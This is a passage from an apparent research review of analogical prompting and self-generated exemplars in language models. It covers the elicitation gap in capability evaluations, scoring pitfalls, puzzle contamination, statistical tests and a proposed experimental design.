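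Being able to reason in writing may matter more. Ramji and Ramji's two-stage prompt told the solver to work step by step, so it could reason at length without writing exemplars. If that is the reason, the one-pass version should do better than the two-stage one when written reasoning is banned on the puzzles.

The one-pass prompts also differed in difficulty. Gwak and colleagues asked for one short problem and its answer, while Ramji and Ramji asked for six translation puzzles. The one-pass failure on puzzles may therefore have been due to that particular prompt.

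Finally, the two-stage prompt includes the language's real name, which may account for some of the gain on puzzles. If so, there is less conflict to explain.

The puzzle results are also hard to reconcile with the correctness explanation, because the strong solvers improved even though many of the generated phrases were probably wrong. Correctness may matter less when the solver also has true data, as it does in a puzzle.

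### Exemplars that have already worked

None of these experiments gave the model a reliable way to tell which of its own exemplars were good. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025) provides one for agents, which are models that act in several steps and see the result of each. The agent attempts a series of training tasks, and the environment signals whether each attempt succeeded. The system stores the successful attempts, with their reasoning, and discards the failures. On a new task, it retrieves the most similar stored attempts at each step and shows them to the agent.

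The experiments tested GPT-4o-mini on household tasks in a text-based world (ALFWorld), database queries (InterCode-SQL) and a game of combining elements to make new ones (Wordcraft). Each agent started with 4 to 18 examples from people.

| Exemplars available | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written only | 73% | 75% | 55% |
| Plus the agent's own successes | 89% | 79% | 64% |
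| Plus only its most useful successes | 90% | 81% | 72% |
| Human-written only, best of three tries | 92% | 80% | 64% |

On ALFWorld, giving the agent its own successes as examples helped about as much as replacing GPT-4o-mini with the stronger GPT-4o, which scored 88% with only the human-written examples.

To pick the most useful successes, Sarukkai and colleagues gave each stored attempt *τ* a score:

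*Q*(*τ*) = Σ *oᵢfᵢ*(*τ*) / Σ *fᵢ*(*τ*)

Here *fᵢ*(*τ*) is the number of times the agent retrieved *τ* during task *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if that task succeeded and 0 if it failed. An attempt retrieved three times in a successful task and once in a failed one would score 0.75. Collections of the highest-scoring successes beat collections of the lowest-scoring ones on ALFWorld and Wordcraft, and on InterCode-SQL while the collections were small. Every attempt in both collections had succeeded, so success alone does not make an attempt a good exemplar. Some attempts had succeeded despite bad decisions, which the agent then repeated.

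This result is encouraging for verified exemplars, but it doesn't isolate the effect of verification. Sarukkai and colleagues left the use of failed attempts to future work, so they can't say how much worse the agent would have done with unfiltered attempts. The system also retrieved similar attempts, so the exemplars were relevant, and they contained facts about the environment that the model had no other way to learn. A model's own verified solutions to GSM8K problems contain only arithmetic it can already do, which may explain why Pushkin and colleagues found so little benefit from them.

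Human-written examples also remained useful. On Wordcraft, an agent that started with no human-written examples kept improving, but after 4,000 training tasks it still performed worse than one that started with a few.

For linguistic puzzles, the counterpart would be to have a model solve old competition puzzles with published answers and keep the worked solutions that led to the right translations. Unlike unverified phrases in Rembong, these solutions would be correct and would demonstrate rule induction. But they would not be written for the target problem, and somebody would have to collect the puzzles and answers, so this approach would lose much of the convenience of analogical prompting.

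### Asking for examples is not enough

In *INSPIRE*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of example, a particular case that supports or refutes a general mathematical statement. The model has to decide whether the statement is true. When they told Qwen2.5-Math-7B to reason "by giving examples" instead of step by step, it used examples more often, but its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to true and false statements, rose only from 38.67 to 39.13. Training the model to use examples well raised the score to 45.91.

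One of their cases shows the difficulty of choosing a useful example. A theorem about shrinking sets states that their sizes approach the size of their intersection, provided the first set has finite size. The model had to judge a version of the theorem without that condition. The original model applied the theorem without checking the condition and got the answer wrong. After the first stage of training, it gave an example but chose finite sets, for which the theorem holds. Only after the second stage did it choose the sets of all numbers from *n* upwards. Each of these sets is infinitely long, but no number belongs to all of them, so their intersection has size zero. Their sizes never approach zero, so the statement is false.

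The result bears only indirectly on analogical prompting, because the model doesn't solve a separate problem in these examples, so they aren't exemplars. But rule induction has the same difficulty. If a model makes up cases to fit a wrong rule, such as "keep the numbers greater than 5," those cases can't show that the rule is wrong.

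## What does a gain show about a model's ability?

GPT-4o answered 21 more linguistic puzzle questions correctly with its own exemplars than with the best ordinary prompt. This gain seems to come only partly from an ability GPT-4o already had. The model wasn't retrained between the two prompts, but the better-scoring prompt also gave it advice on how to approach the puzzles and had it write more text.

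The distinction matters to evaluators, who often want to know what a model could do for a determined user. A score under one prompt shows only the minimum the model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a report on the testing of two models, describes its capability results as "a lower bound", since other prompts, longer attempts or further training might produce better ones. It also says OpenAI tested the models at maximum reasoning effort to get "an upper bound". "Lower bound" is more accurate, because a different prompt might still raise the score at maximum effort.

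### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score under a plain prompt and the best score anyone can reach without retraining it. Let *s*(*p*) be the model's accuracy with procedure *p*, let *p*₀ be the plain prompt, and let *P* be the set of all procedures that leave the model's internal settings alone:

gap = max *s*(*p*) over all *p* in *P* − *s*(*p*₀)

Nobody can try every procedure, so the true gap may be larger than the one an evaluator finds. Many evaluators also count light retraining as elicitation, which would make the gap even larger.

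The same model can score very differently depending on how its abilities are elicited. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the real software problems in *SWE-bench Verified* with a simple scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and runs it step by step). With the best public scaffold, it solved 62.2%, according to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025). *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found larger differences between elicitation methods than between model versions on some agent tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research that likens the gains from elicitation to those from five to twenty times more training compute.

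Chance can also make the gap look larger than it is, because the highest of several scores is likely to be above that prompt's true accuracy. Suppose eight prompts are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 2.9 points, the figure for GPT-4o on modeLing. On average, the highest score will be about four points above the true accuracy. The bias is smaller when all eight prompts are tested on the same questions, because their errors are then partly correlated.

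### Where the exemplars come from

The case for calling the gain elicitation rests on the source of the exemplars. Let *M* be the model, *x* the target problem with its given data, *i* the experimenter's instruction, and *r* the random choices the model makes as it writes. The exemplars *E* depend on nothing else:

*E* = *g*(*M*, *x*, *i*, *r*)

Suppose the instruction contains no information about the hidden rule *f*. The random choices made in sampling the exemplars *E* don't contain any either, so someone who knew everything about the model *M* and the problem *x* would learn nothing more about *f* from the exemplars. In information theory, this is written *I*(*f*; *E* | *M*, *x*) = 0. If accuracy rises, the exemplars must have made the model's existing knowledge, or the given data, easier to use.

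Ramji and Ramji describe their method as eliciting what models know about similarities between grammars, and they attribute the gains to an understanding of language families that the models acquired in training. This explanation doesn't require GPT-4o to know any Rapa Nui beforehand, since the sentences in the puzzle supply the vocabulary. The relevant ability is working out the rule from those sentences, perhaps with help from what the model knows about other Polynesian languages.

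*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that when a well-designed procedure succeeds, it is often unclear whether it revealed a capability the model already had or the model picked it up during the task. This is a serious problem for human-written exemplars, which can teach a method, but less so for self-generated ones, because the model has no outside teacher. That reasoning assumes that one model writes everything and that the instruction doesn't hint at the solution, and the puzzle experiments don't always meet those conditions.

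### When another model writes the exemplars

If a different model *M*′ generates the exemplars, they can contain knowledge that the solver lacks. Llama-3.1-405B scored 5.9 points higher with its own exemplars than with the data-only prompt, and 9.9 points higher with GPT-4o's. Only the 5.9-point gain can count as evidence about Llama alone, because some of the additional 4 points may reflect what GPT-4o knows.

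It is uncertain whether the exemplars give Llama information it lacks, since exemplars from a much weaker model worked almost as well. Testing Llama directly could settle this. Suppose an exemplar shows that adjectives follow nouns in Rembong. If Llama can state this rule without seeing the exemplar, "elicitation" is still the right word, because the exemplar prompts the model to use information it already has. Otherwise, the exemplar supplies that information.

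When a second model writes the exemplars, the score measures a system of two models. Goemans (2026) separates improvements in a base model from those from other sources, such as scaffolds, extra computation when the model is used, or access to restricted assets like biological data. Of these, the second model is most like a scaffold.

Giving a model information can still help diagnose why it fails. *STaD* (2026) describes tests in which models receive some of a problem's intermediate steps. Accuracy rose on all three benchmarks, but the paper doesn't interpret this as improved capability. If a model can solve a problem once it is given a step, the skill needed for that step was missing. Borrowed exemplars could similarly be used to test whether a solver lacks knowledge of related languages or fails for another reason.

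### When the instruction contains a hint

Even when one model both writes the examples and solves the problem, the experimenter may have supplied part of the solution. Ramji and Ramji instruct the model to use languages from the same family, a strategy that a model given the plain prompt would have to think of unaided.

How much a hint gives away depends partly on how widely it applies:

| Text in the prompt | Where it applies | What it supplies |
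|---|---|---|
| "Think step by step" | Almost any task | General advice |
| "Write and solve related problems" | Almost any task | General advice |
| "Use languages from the same family" | Puzzles about languages | A strategy for one kind of task |
| "This language is in the Niger-Congo family" | Puzzles about that language | A fact about the problem |
| "Adjectives follow nouns" | Puzzles about that language | Part of the rule |

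METR (2024) draws a similar distinction in its guidelines on elicitation. If a model fails because it lacks a fact or piece of advice that could go into every prompt, such as today's date, METR calls the failure "spurious" and tells evaluators to fix it. If the model lacks a fact specific to one task, METR treats the failure as a real limitation. An intermediate category, "tradeoffs", covers easy fixes that help on some tasks but may cause trouble on others. The language-family instruction seems to belong there, since it makes sense for Ngadha but not for coloured grids. METR lets evaluators fix these failures too, so using the instruction is legitimate. But METR describes its recommendations as reasoned guesses and had not tested the categories.

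"Elicitation" therefore describes only part of the gain. Knowing some Polynesian grammar is a different ability from realising that it would help with Rapa Nui. A gain may show that GPT-4o has the knowledge and can use it when told to, but the idea of using it came from Ramji and Ramji. The score with the hint better predicts what a linguist could get out of the model, while the score without it better predicts what someone who has never heard of language families could get. The UK AI Security Institute likewise considers how much expertise different users could bring to writing prompts and judging the answers.

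The same problem affects the 29-point difference on *SWE-bench Verified*. The best scaffolds often include knowledge of the benchmark, with separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again, so some of the credit belongs to the people who wrote the scaffolds.

A hint can also supply information without raising the score, as happened when the prompt named the language family.

### When any long output might do

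Part of the gain may come from the extra computation that any long output allows, as Gwak and colleagues' test with random letters suggested. That computation adds no outside information about the problem, so "elicitation" is still accurate, but it is less clear what is being elicited. Unless exemplars improve accuracy more than other text of the same length, the gain is not evidence that the model can reason by analogy.

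The argument about where the exemplars come from also has a weakness, because it sets no limit on how much the model may write and therefore how much computation it may use. A model with unlimited output could try one rule after another until it found one that fit the data, and by that argument it would have had the ability all along. A claim about a model's ability therefore needs such a limit. METR aims to measure what a model could do with a moderate amount of elicitation effort, which is vague but at least excludes an endless search.

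Too small a budget is misleading in a different way. Llama-3.1-405B did far better on modeLing once it had a higher output limit. METR counts token limits that end a run too early as bugs, and it classes all bugs as spurious failures. By that standard, the lower score is weak evidence of the model's ability, and raising the limit fixed a bug.

Repeated attempts need similar care. If a model has probability *p* of getting a question right on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one right answer in *k* attempts is

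1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that guesses blindly among four options would get at least one right answer in ten attempts on 94% of questions. Picking out that answer requires the answer key, which is outside information. Voting selects the model's most common answer without the key, so a gain from voting can still count as elicitation.

### What evaluators and developers ask for

The fullest recent guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It builds on a draft that the US standards agency NIST opened for comment in January 2026 and announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

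The International Network defines elicitation as bringing out a model's abilities to a level that suits the purpose of the evaluation, which need not be the maximum. Its advice on prompts depends on that purpose. Evaluators comparing prompts should keep the other settings fixed. Those testing what a model can do should adapt the prompt to the model, because results from a badly suited prompt show little about how well the model could do with a better one. Evaluators should also record every change, the reason for it and its effect, and report the reasoning effort and the uncertainty of the results.

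The network considers it one of the most serious mistakes to refine a prompt on the same questions that supply the final score. It recommends looking at two to five items by hand, then using 70–80% of the rest to improve the prompt and 20–30% for the final test. But a quarter of modeLing's 272 questions is only 68, and a score of 67% on 68 questions has a standard error of 5.7 points, too large to reliably detect a gain like GPT-4o's. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items matters more, so it would be better to refine the prompt on a different set of puzzles.

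In its protocol, the UK AI Security Institute asks researchers to choose a suitable baseline, run a pilot study and try every prompting technique that could help, including chain of thought. Its researchers also report negative results, which keeps others from repeating failed experiments. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol for registering an evaluation's plan in advance and reporting its results.

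According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. The methods should match both the model's expected use and the resources of people who might misuse it. Examples include prompts, tools, scaffolds, fine-tuning and computation at the time of use. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers should publish their scores as lower bounds and disclose how they obtained them. OpenAI partly does this. It says it tried various prompts and scaffolds, and that it tests capability at maximum effort but safety at the lowest settings, which most people use.

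Neither METR's guidelines nor the network's document gives separate advice on exemplars, so an evaluator could follow either without trying analogical prompting.

### What a null result shows

If self-generated exemplars don't raise a model's score, the model may lack the ability, it may have written bad exemplars, or the plain prompt may already have brought out everything the exemplars could. The last explanation often seems to apply to reasoning models. A null result therefore means something quite different at 90% accuracy than at 10%.

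Faults in the test can also hide an ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports refusals, faulty tool use and other problems found in a review of 6,390 test records. The equivalent on linguistic puzzles would be incomplete or wrongly formatted answers, so somebody has to read the failed outputs.

A lower score doesn't show that an ability is absent either. GPT-4o did much worse on modeLing with the one-pass version, but it still had the ability it showed with the ordinary prompt.

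A null result can limit how large the benefit of one method might be, on one model and one kind of task. Preet and colleagues' results for reasoning models make an average gain much above 0.7 points unlikely on their multiple-choice questions. The limit would be much looser on modeLing. If two prompts got the same score of about 60% there, a calculation that treats the two sets of answers as independent would still allow a true gain of about eight points, as large as GPT-4o's.

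Null results from several methods are stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability than a null result from one. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability, and that any one method would miss the ability 70% of the time if the model had it. After one failure, the probability that the model has the ability falls from 50% to 41%. After five independent failures, it is 14%. Prompting methods tend to fail for the same reasons, though, so five failures are usually weaker evidence than this.

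However many attempts to raise a model's score fail, another might still succeed. METR accepts that within a week another team might try 100 strategies and find one that works. It therefore asks evaluators to declare only that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically.

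## What must a study of this kind control for?

A fair test of analogical prompting changes only whether the model writes exemplars before it answers. But a request for exemplars also makes the output longer, often comes with an instruction to reason, and adds answers to other problems. Those extra answers alone could have reversed the result that Preet and colleagues found for models that weren't already reasoning. Self-generated exemplars beat the direct prompt by 4.69 points when the scoring program read the last answer in each output. If it had read the first answer instead, the same outputs would have scored 25.77 points below the direct prompt.

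### How much the model writes

A fair baseline uses as many tokens as analogical prompting does. In the example about the two pilots, the one-pass output used enough tokens for the model to solve the problem about six times and vote by choosing its most common answer. Voting is easy to combine with exact match, since two translations count as the same answer only if they are identical. If exemplars don't beat the vote, they have no advantage over using the same tokens for repeated attempts.

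A limit on output tokens can also hide a gain in accuracy, because the model may use up its tokens on the exemplars. The best limit differs between models. When Ramji and Ramji raised it from 512 to 4,096 tokens for their baseline with the Spanish exemplar, GPT-3.5-turbo gained 8.1 points and Mixtral-8x22B 8.8, but Mixtral-8x7B lost 4.4. Experimenters should set the limit well above what any prompt needs and report how many outputs still reach it.

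A study should also count the tokens each model used, because a setting may not do what its name suggests. When Preet and colleagues requested no reasoning from GPT-5, it still reasoned on 18.2% of the questions, averaging 1,369 reasoning tokens on each. They could exclude GPT-5 from their comparison of reasoning on and off only because they had logged every token.

### A baseline that gets the same chance

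A baseline that keeps the model from writing out its reasoning makes almost any longer prompt look good. Preet and colleagues' 4.69-point gain shrank to 0.28 points when the baseline included a step-by-step instruction. The simplest safeguard is to write the analogical prompt first, then create the baseline by deleting only the sentences about exemplars. Everything else, such as a request to explain the solution, then appears in both prompts.

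Ramji and Ramji's prompts differ in more than the exemplars. Two of their three baselines tell the model to "use only the information" in the translated sentences, while the two-stage version tells it to draw on related languages. The restriction could have lowered the baselines' scores, but it probably had little effect on GPT-4o, which scored 59.19% with it and 58.09% with a prompt that lacked it.

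Trying several prompts on one side and keeping the best also biases the comparison. GPT-4o's baseline was the highest of five scores, which came from two wordings of the data-only prompt, one step-by-step prompt, and two token limits for the prompt with the Spanish exemplar. Its score with its own exemplars came from a single pair of prompts. If the five baselines were equally good and any two of them disagreed on 15% of the 272 questions, the highest would be about two points above the true accuracy on average, so GPT-4o's gain of 7.7 points may be too low. Choosing the best of several generators inflates the gain. Experimenters can avoid both biases by giving each side the same number of attempts on a separate set of puzzles and using only the best from each side in the final test.

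Baselines copied from other papers are riskier still, even when the model and the test are nominally the same. Llama-3.1-8B scored 86.1% on GSM8K (183 of 1,319 questions wrong) when Cheng, Pan and colleagues told it to reason step by step. Pushkin and colleagues reported 81.4% for the same model with the same kind of prompt. If a researcher tested only a new method and copied its baseline, the measured gain would differ by 4.7 points depending on which of these scores they used. Ramji and Ramji's large gains on LINGOLY have this weakness, because they took their baseline from Bean, Hellsten and colleagues' *LINGOLY* (2024). A published score is still useful for checking that a new setup works, but the baseline should come from the same setup as the method.

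### Sensitivity to wording

Even trivial changes to a prompt can change a model's score. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the formatting, such as capital letters, colons and spacing, on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten formats for each task. The median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B.

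Formatting also changed which model came out ahead. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other model led by at least two points in a second format 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 questions. Significance tests account for chance in the choice of questions but not in the choice of wording.

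Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that rigid scoring causes much of this sensitivity to prompt wording. They tried 12 wordings with seven models. When they scored the open-weight model Gemma-2 on school science questions by comparing the probabilities it gave to the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the wordings. When they had another language model compare its written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation of its accuracy fell from 28 points to 0.5. Sclar and colleagues' main results also rely on comparing probabilities, so the criticism applies to those results too.

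The remaining variation matters when the gains are small. For two of the other models, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, the standard deviation was about one point even with the better scoring. The best and worst of 12 wordings would then typically differ by about three points, which is as large as many of the gains reported for analogical prompting. Individual answers changed more than the averages did. When people checked samples from six benchmarks, all 12 wordings led to the same verdict on only 73% of the questions.

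Stronger models seem less sensitive to prompt wording. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) reports near-perfect agreement across four wordings for GPT-5 (0.947) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.964), on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, while weaker open models often changed their predictions. But these were clinical tasks with images, so the result may not hold for translation puzzles. An experimenter should write several versions of every prompt, including the baselines, and report the range of scores.

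### Finding the answer in the output

Analogical prompting makes scoring unusually error-prone because the output contains several answers. Preet and colleagues' prompt asked for the answers to the three exemplars and the target problem in the same format, each as a JSON object, a short piece of structured text that a program can read. A model that followed the instructions therefore wrote four objects.

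| | Self-generated exemplars | The other seven techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with more than one answer object | 95.40% | 1.34% |
| Accuracy lost by reading the first object instead of the last | 30.46 points | 0.10 points on average |

In 72.25% of the outputs with self-generated exemplars, the first object differed from the last. A scoring program that read the first object instead of the last therefore usually scored the answer to a practice problem, which cut measured accuracy from 52.96% to 22.50%. An experimenter who checked the program only on the other techniques would have had no reason to suspect a fault.

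Common scoring programs for GSM8K take the last number in the output as the model's answer, which can also cause errors. Cheng, Pan and colleagues found that this marked correct zero-shot answers wrong, because their prompt had the model put its answer in a box and the model sometimes wrote another number afterwards. In one case, the model boxed the correct answer, 6, but the program read 12. Exemplars reduced such errors because they ended with a phrase like "So the answer is 6," which the model imitated. As a result, few-shot prompting consistently beat zero-shot prompting. When the researchers made the program read the boxed answer instead, zero-shot prompting did best.

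They also removed parts of the exemplars while still using the faulty program. Exemplars with no question or working still raised the score if they kept the phrase "So the answer is." Without that phrase, the score fell to the zero-shot level. In this test, the exemplars mostly taught the model how to end its answer. Self-generated exemplars could do the same, since a model that has just written three answers in the required format may be more likely to format the fourth correctly.

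The worst errors occur when a study applies a scoring rule designed for short answers to a chain of thought. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) gave school science questions to five small models and scored the first character of each output. Accuracy averaged 79.6% over four ordinary prompts. With a prompt that requested reasoning, it fell to 14.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the outputs began with words like "The" and "Let." Searching the same outputs for phrases such as "Final answer" raised the score to 75.5%. Having each model add a single letter after its reasoning raised it to 80.8%, so the reasoning had hardly changed the models' accuracy.

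In analogical prompting, the answers to the exemplars and the answer to the target problem should have different labels, such as "Example answer" and "Final answer". It also helps to keep every output and score it again with a different rule. If the two scoring rules give noticeably different results, someone has to read the outputs where they disagree.

Hand correction introduces its own bias if the reader knows which prompt produced an output or uses a loose standard. Ramji and Ramji checked whether a response contained the correct translation. This standard favours responses that give several candidates, as GPT-4o's did when it was uncertain. A stricter procedure would hide the prompt from the reader, accept only the model's final answer, and report how many scores the reader changed for each prompt.

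A language model could do some of this reading, as it did for Hua and colleagues, but it should only extract the answer, which should then be scored by exact match. On linguistic puzzles, a near miss can come from a completely wrong rule. In an example from Khouja et al., the word for "iguana" in Ulwa, a language of Nicaragua, is *kahma*, and the solver has to insert *-mana-* inside it to get *kahmanama*, "your iguana" said to several people. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote *kahmana*, which looks close but has the wrong form of the possessive in the wrong place.

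### Puzzles the model already knows

A model that saw a puzzle in training may recall the answer whatever the prompt, which leaves less room for exemplars to help. Recall can also create a gain, because a prompt to recall related problems may lead the model to reproduce published puzzles and their solutions. Bean and colleagues controlled for recall by also testing models without the given data. This detects memorized answers, but not partial knowledge of a language that becomes useful only with the data.

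Khouja et al. built LINGOLY-TOO to remove that partial knowledge as well. They took 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, deleted the names of languages, language families and places, and respelled the foreign words. Random respelling would have ruined many of the puzzles, so experts wrote a separate set of rules for each one. In a Turkish puzzle, for example, the solver has to notice that the vowel in the suffix meaning "without" depends on the vowel before it. The suffix is *-siz* after *e* or *i* and *-suz* after *o* or *u*, and the other four vowels form two more such pairs. A respelling may therefore exchange the pair *e, i* for the pair *o, u*, but it can't split either pair. Each puzzle has up to six respelled versions, and together with the originals they contain 6,995 questions.

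Disguising the puzzles largely prevents recall. When GPT-4o was not given the puzzle data, it still answered 8% of the original questions correctly, but only 2% of the disguised ones. In one original puzzle, it translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh with no Welsh examples. When the models were given the data, disguising the puzzles lowered the best models' scores from about 0.59 to 0.48.

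Some of that drop may come from the strange spelling. Khouja et al. gave 172 people either an original or a disguised version of one of six easier puzzles, and the disguise lowered their scores by 5.7 points. Reasoning models lost 5.8 points on the same six puzzles. But on the puzzles in Japanese and Finnish, the average drop across all the models was 59 points, far too large for odd spelling to explain. Scores also fell on five puzzles from 2025 that the competition had not yet published online, so the models were probably relying on knowledge of the languages, not just memorised answers.

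A model may score lower on one altered question because of the new wording rather than because it had memorised the original. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models often fail a question in its original wording and then answer a paraphrase correctly. Averaging scores over several altered versions of each question reduces this problem.

Disguised puzzles could also help explain the gains from the two-stage version. Without the language's name, the generator can't reliably find a real related language. If the experimenter restores the name in every prompt, including the baselines, but keeps the disguised spelling, the generator can write phrases in a related language. These may give useful hints about word order, but their words will no longer resemble those in the puzzle. A gain would then suggest that the exemplars helped through shared grammar rather than similar vocabulary.

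### Could it be chance?

When two prompts face the same questions, only the questions on which they differ show which is better. Let *b* be the number that only the analogical prompt gets right and *c* the number that only the baseline gets right. If the prompts are equally good, each of these questions is like a coin toss, so *b* − *c* has a standard deviation of √(*b* + *c*). McNemar's test, which Sclar and colleagues used for their model comparisons, divides one by the other:

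*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

The result is significant at the 5% level if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96. GPT-4o gained a net 21 questions on modeLing with its own exemplars, so the gain is significant if *b* + *c*, the number of questions whose outcome changed, is less than (21 / 1.96)², or about 115 of the 272 questions (42%). If the two sets of answers had been unrelated, about 127 outcomes would have changed, so the real number was probably well below 115. If it was 41 (15%), then 31 answers improved and 10 got worse, and *z* is 3.3.

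Llama-3.1-405B's net gain of five questions is too small to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Even if five answers improved and none got worse, chance alone would produce a result that one-sided 6% of the time, which is how often five coin tosses all land the same way.

The test assumes that the questions are independent, but those in one linguistic puzzle depend on the same rules. A safer test treats each puzzle as a unit. If *dⱼ* is the net gain on puzzle *j*, then

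*z* = Σ *dⱼ* / √(Σ *dⱼ*²)

The modeLing puzzles have 5.7 questions on average. If all the questions in a puzzle always changed together, *z* for GPT-4o would fall from 3.3 to about 1.4, which is not significant. The true value lies between the two, and Ramji and Ramji could calculate it from GPT-4o's answers to each question.

A similar calculation gives the number of questions a new study needs. Let *δ* be the gain it should detect and *ψ* the share of questions that change outcome. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level,

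*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² *ψ* / *δ*²

With a 3-point gain and 15% of outcomes changing, this is 7.84 × 0.15 / 0.03², or about 1,300 questions. The 15% is realistic for mathematics, since adding exemplars changed about 14% of Llama-3.1-8B's outcomes on GSM8K. Harder tasks may have a higher rate, which raises the number of questions in proportion:

| Gain to detect | If 15% of outcomes change | If 30% change |
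|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1,300 | 2,600 |
| 5 points | 470 | 940 |
| 8 points | 180 | 370 |

These numbers apply to independent questions. LINGOLY-TOO's 6,995 questions come from 82 puzzles, and six disguised versions of one puzzle all have the same solution, so the set contains far fewer than 6,995 independent questions.

Showing that exemplars make no difference takes even more data, because a result may fail to reach significance only because the study was too small. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) uses a suitable method. It gave eight models law-school admission questions under three prompts and tested whether the scores were equivalent to within two points. Such a test succeeds only if the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. If changing the prompt changes whether the model is correct on 15% of questions, and the prompts are equally good overall, an 80% chance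 of success requires about 3,200 questions.

### A design for rule induction

List functions are a good place to start because a program can produce thousands of them by combining simple operations into new rules, such as "keep the numbers greater than the first number, then reverse the list." A model is therefore unlikely to have seen the exact task before. Each task would have a different rule, eight given pairs and one new input, so the answers would be close to independent. A program can also check every pair in an exemplar against its stated rule.

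The study would need seven conditions:

| Condition | What the model works from | Compare with | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | The target problem alone | – | – |
| Chain of thought, equal tokens | A step-by-step instruction, with a vote over repeated answers | Plain | Extra reasoning |
| Human exemplars | Three list puzzles solved by people, with the same instruction and vote | Chain of thought, equal tokens | A good demonstration |
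| Own relevant exemplars, one pass | Three list puzzles it has just written and solved | Chain of thought, equal tokens | The whole method, against another use of the same tokens |
| Own relevant exemplars, two stages | The same three puzzles, pasted into a new prompt | Own relevant exemplars, one pass | The act of writing them |
| Own irrelevant exemplars, two stages | Three word problems of similar length that it wrote and solved earlier | Own relevant exemplars, two stages | Relevance, if both sets are equally correct |
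| Corrected exemplars, two stages | The relevant exemplars with their mistakes fixed | Own relevant exemplars, two stages | The harm done by mistakes |

Every condition except the plain one should include the same step-by-step instruction. The two-stage prompts should show the target problem both before and after the exemplars, so that the order of the text doesn't favour the one-pass version.

Correcting a model's exemplars can give the model outside help, as GPT-4's answers probably did in Qin and colleagues' experiment. To limit this, a program can correct the outputs in an exemplar, and the original model can then rewrite any working that no longer fits. Relevant exemplars may also contain more mistakes than irrelevant ones, so the fairest test of relevance compares the two after correcting both.

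The model should also write its rule as a short program, which a computer then runs on the new input. If exemplars raise the share of correct programs, they help the model find rules. If they raise only the accuracy of the answers the model works out itself, they help it apply rules.

The experimenter should name one main comparison in advance, and the natural choice is between the one-pass version and chain of thought with equal tokens. If each of the six comparisons in the table had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 26%. Dividing the 5% threshold by six corrects for this, but it raises the number of tasks needed to detect a 3-point gain from 1,300 to about 2,000.

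The same conditions would work on linguistic puzzles, with irrelevant exemplars drawn from Finnish or another well-documented unrelated language and relevant exemplars corrected by speakers of the related languages. But modeLing and LINGOLY-TOO together have only 130 puzzles, a limit that list functions don't have. In the worst case, where all the questions in a puzzle change together, a study using those puzzles could reliably detect only gains of about ten points or more. With list functions, seven conditions on 1,300 tasks require 9,100 scored answers for each model, far fewer than the 480,927 that Preet and colleagues scored.
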